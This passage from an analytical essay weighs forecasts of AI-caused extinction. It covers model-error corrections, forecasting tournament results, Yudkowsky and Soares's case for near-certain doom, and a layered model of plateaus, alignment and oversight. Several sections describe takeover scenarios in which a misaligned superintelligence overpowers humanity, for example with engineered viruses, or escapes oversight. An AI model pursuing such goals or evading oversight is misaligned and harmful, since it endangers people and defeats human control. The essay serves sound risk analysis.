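If the risk by 2100 is the experts' 3 percent when the argument fails, the chance that it fails can be at most 0.38 / 3, or about 13 percent. A superforecaster could have accepted the experts' figure, allowed a one-in-eight chance that the argument was wrong, and still answered 0.38 percent. The objection therefore works well for this forecast.

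For 2030, the same division gives 0.0001 / 0.02, or 0.5 percent. Someone who answered one in a million and accepted the experts' fallback must have been at least 99.5 percent sure of their reasons, which is a lot of confidence in a view about a new technology. But a superforecaster doesn't have to accept the fallback. Eight years is a short time for people to invent a machine that can kill nearly everyone and for the machine to do it, so the risk might be tiny even if the usual reasons for thinking so were flawed.

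A reader may still suspect that the forecasters allowed too little for error, but would need evidence about these forecasters, or about forecasts like theirs, to support that. The general fact that arguments sometimes fail isn't enough, because the forecasters knew that too.

### Errors about AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

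One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent probability should happen about once in 43 tries. But AI also did better than expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In *The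 AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) adds that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander also reports that some experts do not think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't show that they underestimated extinction too, because extinction requires more than rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in time and a 1.5 percent chance that it then causes extinction (both numbers are invented). Her forecast of extinction is the product, about 0.38 percent. If she learns that such AI is certain to arrive, her forecast rises to 1.5 percent, which is four times as high but half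 the experts' figure. She can't judge from mathematics benchmarks whether the 1.5 percent is too low, because it depends on what the AI would try to do, how well people would defend themselves and how many live out of reach. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up had already given powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, yet their median forecast for catastrophe was 0.12 percent.

Faster AI progress can also change the rest of the calculation, in either direction. It leaves less time to make AI safe, but it can also alarm people into acting, as GPT-4 did. Capabilities can also improve before they have much effect on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

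Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the overall results give no reason to prefer either group. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, including how worried they were about extinction.

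### How far to trust very small probabilities

A survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament raises a different doubt. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

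A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) asked whether the experts' high figures might have the same cause. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the format had mattered less in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker in superforecasters and still change the estimates enormously.

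If percentages push people towards larger numbers, the superforecasters' considered view might be lower than 0.38 percent. The sceptic's fallback estimate in the model-error argument, P(X|¬A), is just as sensitive to the wording of the question. The problem is worst for the 2030 forecast, because few people have a feel for the difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 percent. Even people who work with such numbers make mistakes. Hadshar, for example, lists Fodor's estimate of 1 in 2,000 as 0.0005 percent, a hundred times too low, apparently because someone read the decimal 0.0005 as a percentage.

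In the tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical. Some participants remembered good discussions late in the tournament, but others remembered careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

The background material on AI risk listed earlier estimates, including Ord's one in ten and several of 5 percent. A participant who answered 22 percent suspected that others treated Ord's figure as the highest they could respectably go and stayed below it. Another reader thought the list had raised the experts' estimates towards 5 percent. The experts were also more likely to have heard the case for worry before, since 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

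Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the lower forecasts. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24 percent, though that group had only five members. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, and they suspect that people look for confirming evidence when their forecasts won't be tested soon.

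But a forecaster can predict what other people think without knowing what will happen. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often talk. If most of them shared a mistake, a forecaster who made the same mistake would have found their answers easy to predict.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a probability of 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. In September the institute added the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of forecasts by four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published by the institute, gives both sets of figures.

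All the numbers in this table are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity (at least 10 percent, for AIRO), so none of them is comparable with the 0.38 percent forecast of extinction.

| AI catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | AIRO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01 percent | 0.35 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.47 percent |
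| 2050 | 0.73 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 2100 | 2.13 percent | 12 percent | 5 percent | 12.3 percent |

The LEAP experts gave lower figures for 2050 and 2100 than the XPT's AI experts had given four years earlier, although AI had advanced faster than expected in between. So a group of experts can know about the recent progress and still put the risk well below the earlier panel's estimate. Because the panels differ, the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried.

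LEAP also asked how the speed of AI progress affects the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. This fivefold increase is close to the one superforecasters reported in 2022 when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. For smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62 percent.

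In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four AI models gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. AIRO's forecasts are closer to those of the XPT's experts than to those of its superforecasters. The institute takes them seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that result is evidence about ordinary questions, which resolve soon and often. It is also doubtful that the models' forecasts are independent of the human ones, because, according to AIRO, each model searches the web before it answers, and it may well find the human forecasts there.

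At this level, correcting for model error changes the estimate only modestly. If the LEAP experts' 5 percent has a one-in-ten chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk in that case is AIRO's 12.3 percent, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises to 5.7 percent.

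## Whether the argument also lowers very high estimates

Some people think AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The model-error argument also lowers estimates this high. Ord and colleagues mentioned this only in passing because their paper was about catastrophes that experts call very unlikely.

Suppose someone's argument gives a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. If the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall probability is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 10, or about 81 percent. The chance of survival rises from 1 percent to about 19 percent. The overall probability falls below 50 percent only if the chance of a flaw is above 55 percent, so the person would have to think their own argument more likely wrong than right. The table keeps the stated estimate at 99 percent, and all its numbers are illustrative.

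| Chance of argument failure | Risk if the argument fails | Overall probability | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 98 percent | 2 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 89 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 81 percent | 19 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.1 percent | 79 percent | 21 percent |
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 46 percent | 54 percent |

For a near-certain estimate, the risk if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), makes little difference. Cutting it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the corrected estimate by only two percentage points. When the stated estimate is one in a million, the same cut can lower the corrected estimate about a hundredfold. Lowering a near-certain estimate substantially therefore requires finding fault with the argument behind it.

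The change from 99 to 81 percent hardly matters for a decision about caution, because nobody who believed either number would want the machine built. Raising an estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand can matter a great deal, since it may turn a risk that nobody would pay to reduce into one that warrants precautions. Lowering a high estimate matters more to people considering desperate measures. Suppose a measure would give humanity a 10 percent chance of survival but rule out every other way of surviving. It would be a tenfold improvement if the chance of survival were otherwise 1 percent, but would cut that chance nearly in half if it were otherwise 19 percent.

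### The case for near-certainty

The best-known defenders of near-certainty are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with roughly today's methods and understanding. Developers train such systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose the goals the systems end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to leave no room for humans. They also expect a superintelligence to win any conflict, and they think humanity would get no second try.

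The condition matters because Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for an international ban. Someone who is 99 percent confident in their thesis but gives a ban a 30 percent chance of working (an invented number) should put the overall probability at about 69 percent, before any correction for model error. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes their estimate of humanity's present chance of survival as about 0 percent. Yudkowsky thinks people are handling the problem badly in so many ways that fixing any one would barely help.

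In *Resources for Introduction*, the book's first online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" how they can be so sure about something that has never happened. They consider it hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive and how it would kill people, but easy to predict the outcome. Similarly, someone who can't predict the moves a top chess program will make against a beginner can still predict that it will win.

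The chess comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a fight, but the argument also requires that a fight happen. For that step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* calls this a fair intuition pump but says it can't be decisive until someone addresses the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the book in a blog post of the same name, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but is "not nearly as confident". He doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

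A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If disaster required a bad answer to all three, a person would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each bad answer to be 99 percent sure of disaster.

### Sempere's doubts

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has explained why estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070 make him uneasy. His own estimate is about 10 percent. Most of his reasons concern how people come to believe the arguments, so they bear on P(¬A), the chance that the arguments fail.

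He first argues that the debate has a selection effect, because a small, clever community has spent years looking for arguments that AI will be dangerous and no community has put the same effort into the opposite case. A colleague in his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. Believers devote careers to answering objections, while people who find the religion absurd do something else, so the believers will seem to be winning the debate whether or not they are right.

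Sempere also suspects that social pressure is part of the reason people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He helped at a summer camp where, he thinks, cutting teenagers off from their normal lives made them more open to strange ideas, true or false.

Sempere also objects to long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. Much of the case for AI risk dates from the 2000s, when its proponents imagined machines quite unlike today's neural networks, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He gives the example of a tax on land value, which looks perfectly efficient because nobody can respond to it by producing less land. The problem appears when somebody has to measure what the land is worth without the buildings on it. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but he doubts that we can infer much from this about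 the systems of the next few decades, whose dangers may first appear in milder forms.

One reader replied that the field is now old enough for selection to matter less. If people have already found hundreds of arguments on both sides, the missing ones are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. The reader also thought that the move to neural networks had made disaster more likely, because engineers have so little control over what happens inside them. P(X|¬A) could therefore be high, since the new kind of AI could be just as dangerous even if the old theory is wrong about how AI works.

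Sempere's remedy is close to the model-error formula. He has a weak impression that some of the most worried people accept a model's figure without this correction. Another reader, whose estimate was near 5 percent, had already discounted the experts' figures for much the same reasons as Sempere. The reader added that if outsiders always do this, worried experts have an incentive to give more extreme numbers.

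### Many routes to disaster

Soares argues that methods such as Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of several premises, give estimates that are too low, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways and any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

With independent routes, the numbers do climb quickly. Ten routes with a 30 percent chance each would give a 97 percent chance of disaster. But suppose all ten depend on the assumption that training will give powerful AI goals that conflict with human survival, and that this assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false. The total falls to 78 percent. Adding another hundred routes of the same sort could never take it above 80 percent. (These numbers are all invented.)

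Many of the proposed routes share assumptions. An AI might kill people with an engineered virus or with microscopic machines, but as one critic observed, either would require materials, an advanced laboratory and probably time to test designs. A single obstacle could therefore stop both plans. People also have several ways to defend themselves, such as cutting the power or calling in the army. Misuse is a more independent route, since a terrorist with an obedient AI could cause a disaster even if the AI had no hostile goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their near-certainty on misuse.

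### AI Survival Stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, and they look a few thousand years ahead. Their model has four layers of safety:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
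- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one layer works, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that all the earlier ones failed. The table shows their sample estimates of the percent chance that each layer succeeds.

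| Type of forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent. Their model is equally hard to reconcile with near-certainty of catastrophe. Even the pessimist, who gives each layer a one-in-ten chance of working, leaves humanity about a one-in-three chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence, so the two plateau layers drop out and the pessimist's risk estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. To reach 99 percent with two equally weak layers,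 a person would have to give alignment and oversight about a half-percent chance each.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers depend on one another. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if somebody has solved alignment. If half of all oversight methods depend on alignment in this way, then once alignment has failed, the chance of successful oversight drops from 50 to 25 percent, and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent becomes 9.4 percent. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is about a half. If some other methods depend on a successful ban, the figure reaches 10.4 percent.

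This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 50 percent for oversight was already supposed to be its chance of success after alignment has failed. Grossi admits that the equation stays the same, but he has found an easy mistake to make when filling in the numbers. He also notes that trying one layer can weaken another, which the model leaves out. If a ban slows safety research and then collapses, people may face a powerful AI with outdated means of controlling it.

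Grossi's other criticism, that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, lowers the estimate. One extra layer with a 50 percent chance of working halves the result to 3.1 percent, and four such layers cut it to 0.39 percent. He sees no sensible way to decide how many there are, and concludes that nobody can give a definite figure or even a range for the risk.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that researchers who list ways to survive will miss some and overestimate the risk, while those who list ways to be destroyed will miss some and underestimate it. He therefore recommends using both methods, treating the first estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. His example of a missed way to survive is a world with many powerful, misaligned AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it.

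In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party from a list of the usual reasons for staying away: illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend is unlikely to have a reason that isn't on the list. But people know the usual reasons because they have been to many parties, and nobody has seen superintelligence arrive. The model also gives an upper bound only if the probabilities for the listed stories are right, so someone too optimistic about alignment can get an estimate that is too low.

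### Doubt about the inputs

Forecasters who are equally unsure about each step can reach opposite conclusions about the overall risk. The moderate optimist gives each of four layers a 50 percent chance of failing, and because all four must fail for a catastrophe to happen, the risk is 6.25 percent. Now suppose instead that humanity survives only if four things all go right. Perhaps researchers must solve alignment, every leading company must use the solution, it must work the first time, and governments must stop everyone else from building unsafe AI. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of survival is 6.25 percent and the risk is 93.75 percent. Much of the dispute over high estimates is about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

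Uncertainty about the individual probabilities can likewise make either a low or a high risk more likely. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely cases, with risks of 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. The average is 25 percent, the same as for two steps of 50 percent, but the risk is below 10 percent in three of the four cases. If safety requires the two steps instead, these figures are the chances of survival, and the risk is above 90 percent in three of the four cases.

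Alex Bates based *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) on this effect. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk and put their answers into a six-step model adapted from Carlsmith's, repeatedly drawing values from the whole spread of answers instead of multiplying six single numbers. He concluded that once somebody has built AI with general human-level abilities, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3 percent. His best single estimate was 1.6 percent.

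That estimate is a geometric mean, and a commenter objected that this is the wrong average for a person's overall probability. Suppose you use a fair coin to choose which of two biased coins to flip, one that lands heads 99 percent of the time and one that lands heads 1 percent of the time. Your chance of heads on the second flip is 50 percent, but the geometric mean of 99 percent and 1 percent is about 10 percent. The commenter thought the right average might raise Bates's figure to 9.65 percent.

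Bates's method deals with parameter uncertainty but not with the chance that the argument itself fails. All his simulated worlds have the same six steps, each necessary for disaster. If Soares is right that the steps are the wrong way to describe the problem, no amount of sampling will reveal it. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure, which he left for a later essay.

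### What remains when the arguments fail

Richard Chappell considers what someone should believe if no particular argument convinces them. He spreads his confidence over several approaches. Humanity has never wiped itself out, which is reassuring, but many AI experts are worried, and earlier human species did badly once cleverer competitors arrived. He estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes this century at about 0.1 to 5 percent, and leans towards 1 percent. He calls these "basically made-up numbers" and accepts that better-informed people may reasonably go higher or lower.

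If Chappell's range is the fallback for a 99 percent estimate with a 20 percent chance of failure, the overall probability is between 79 and 80 percent. For a one-in-a-million estimate with a 5 percent chance of failure, the same range gives an overall probability between 0.005 and 0.25 percent. Choosing the fallback is therefore mostly a problem for people who want to correct very low estimates. Chappell's figures are also an imperfect fallback, because he has already given some weight to the gloomy arguments, and the fallback is meant for the case where those arguments have failed.

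The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. For AI there are no comparable past events and no tested theory. They add that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The model-error formula needs both numbers, so on their view anyone who uses it is guessing.

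A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their very high or very low estimates are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. A habit of never going above 99 percent would be equally hard to detect.

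They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy should also be good if the risk turns out to be high.

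The precautionary principle is another way to act without a trusted probability estimate. On one version, a government should avoid any policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Kate Vredenburgh points out, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), that this version is hard to apply to a danger that builds up slowly, because no single year of AI development looks alarming. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year's work makes the next year's work harder to stop, and that a government should count this effect too.

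In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging these figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what form the computers would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped it anticipate laptops and games consoles.

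Harford was responding to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had written that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 percent "within the next decade". Chivers (September 2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed the warning. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, but that is a broader outcome than extinction.

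Neither figure is extreme enough to determine whether correcting for model error would raise or lower it. Suppose the argument behind each has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. If the risk in that case is 1 percent, the 10 percent estimate falls to 8.2 percent and the 25 percent estimate falls to 20.2 percent. But the flaw might be an optimistic assumption, such as that companies would notice a dangerous system in time and switch it off. If the risk without that assumption is 30 percent, the estimates rise to 14 and 26 percent.
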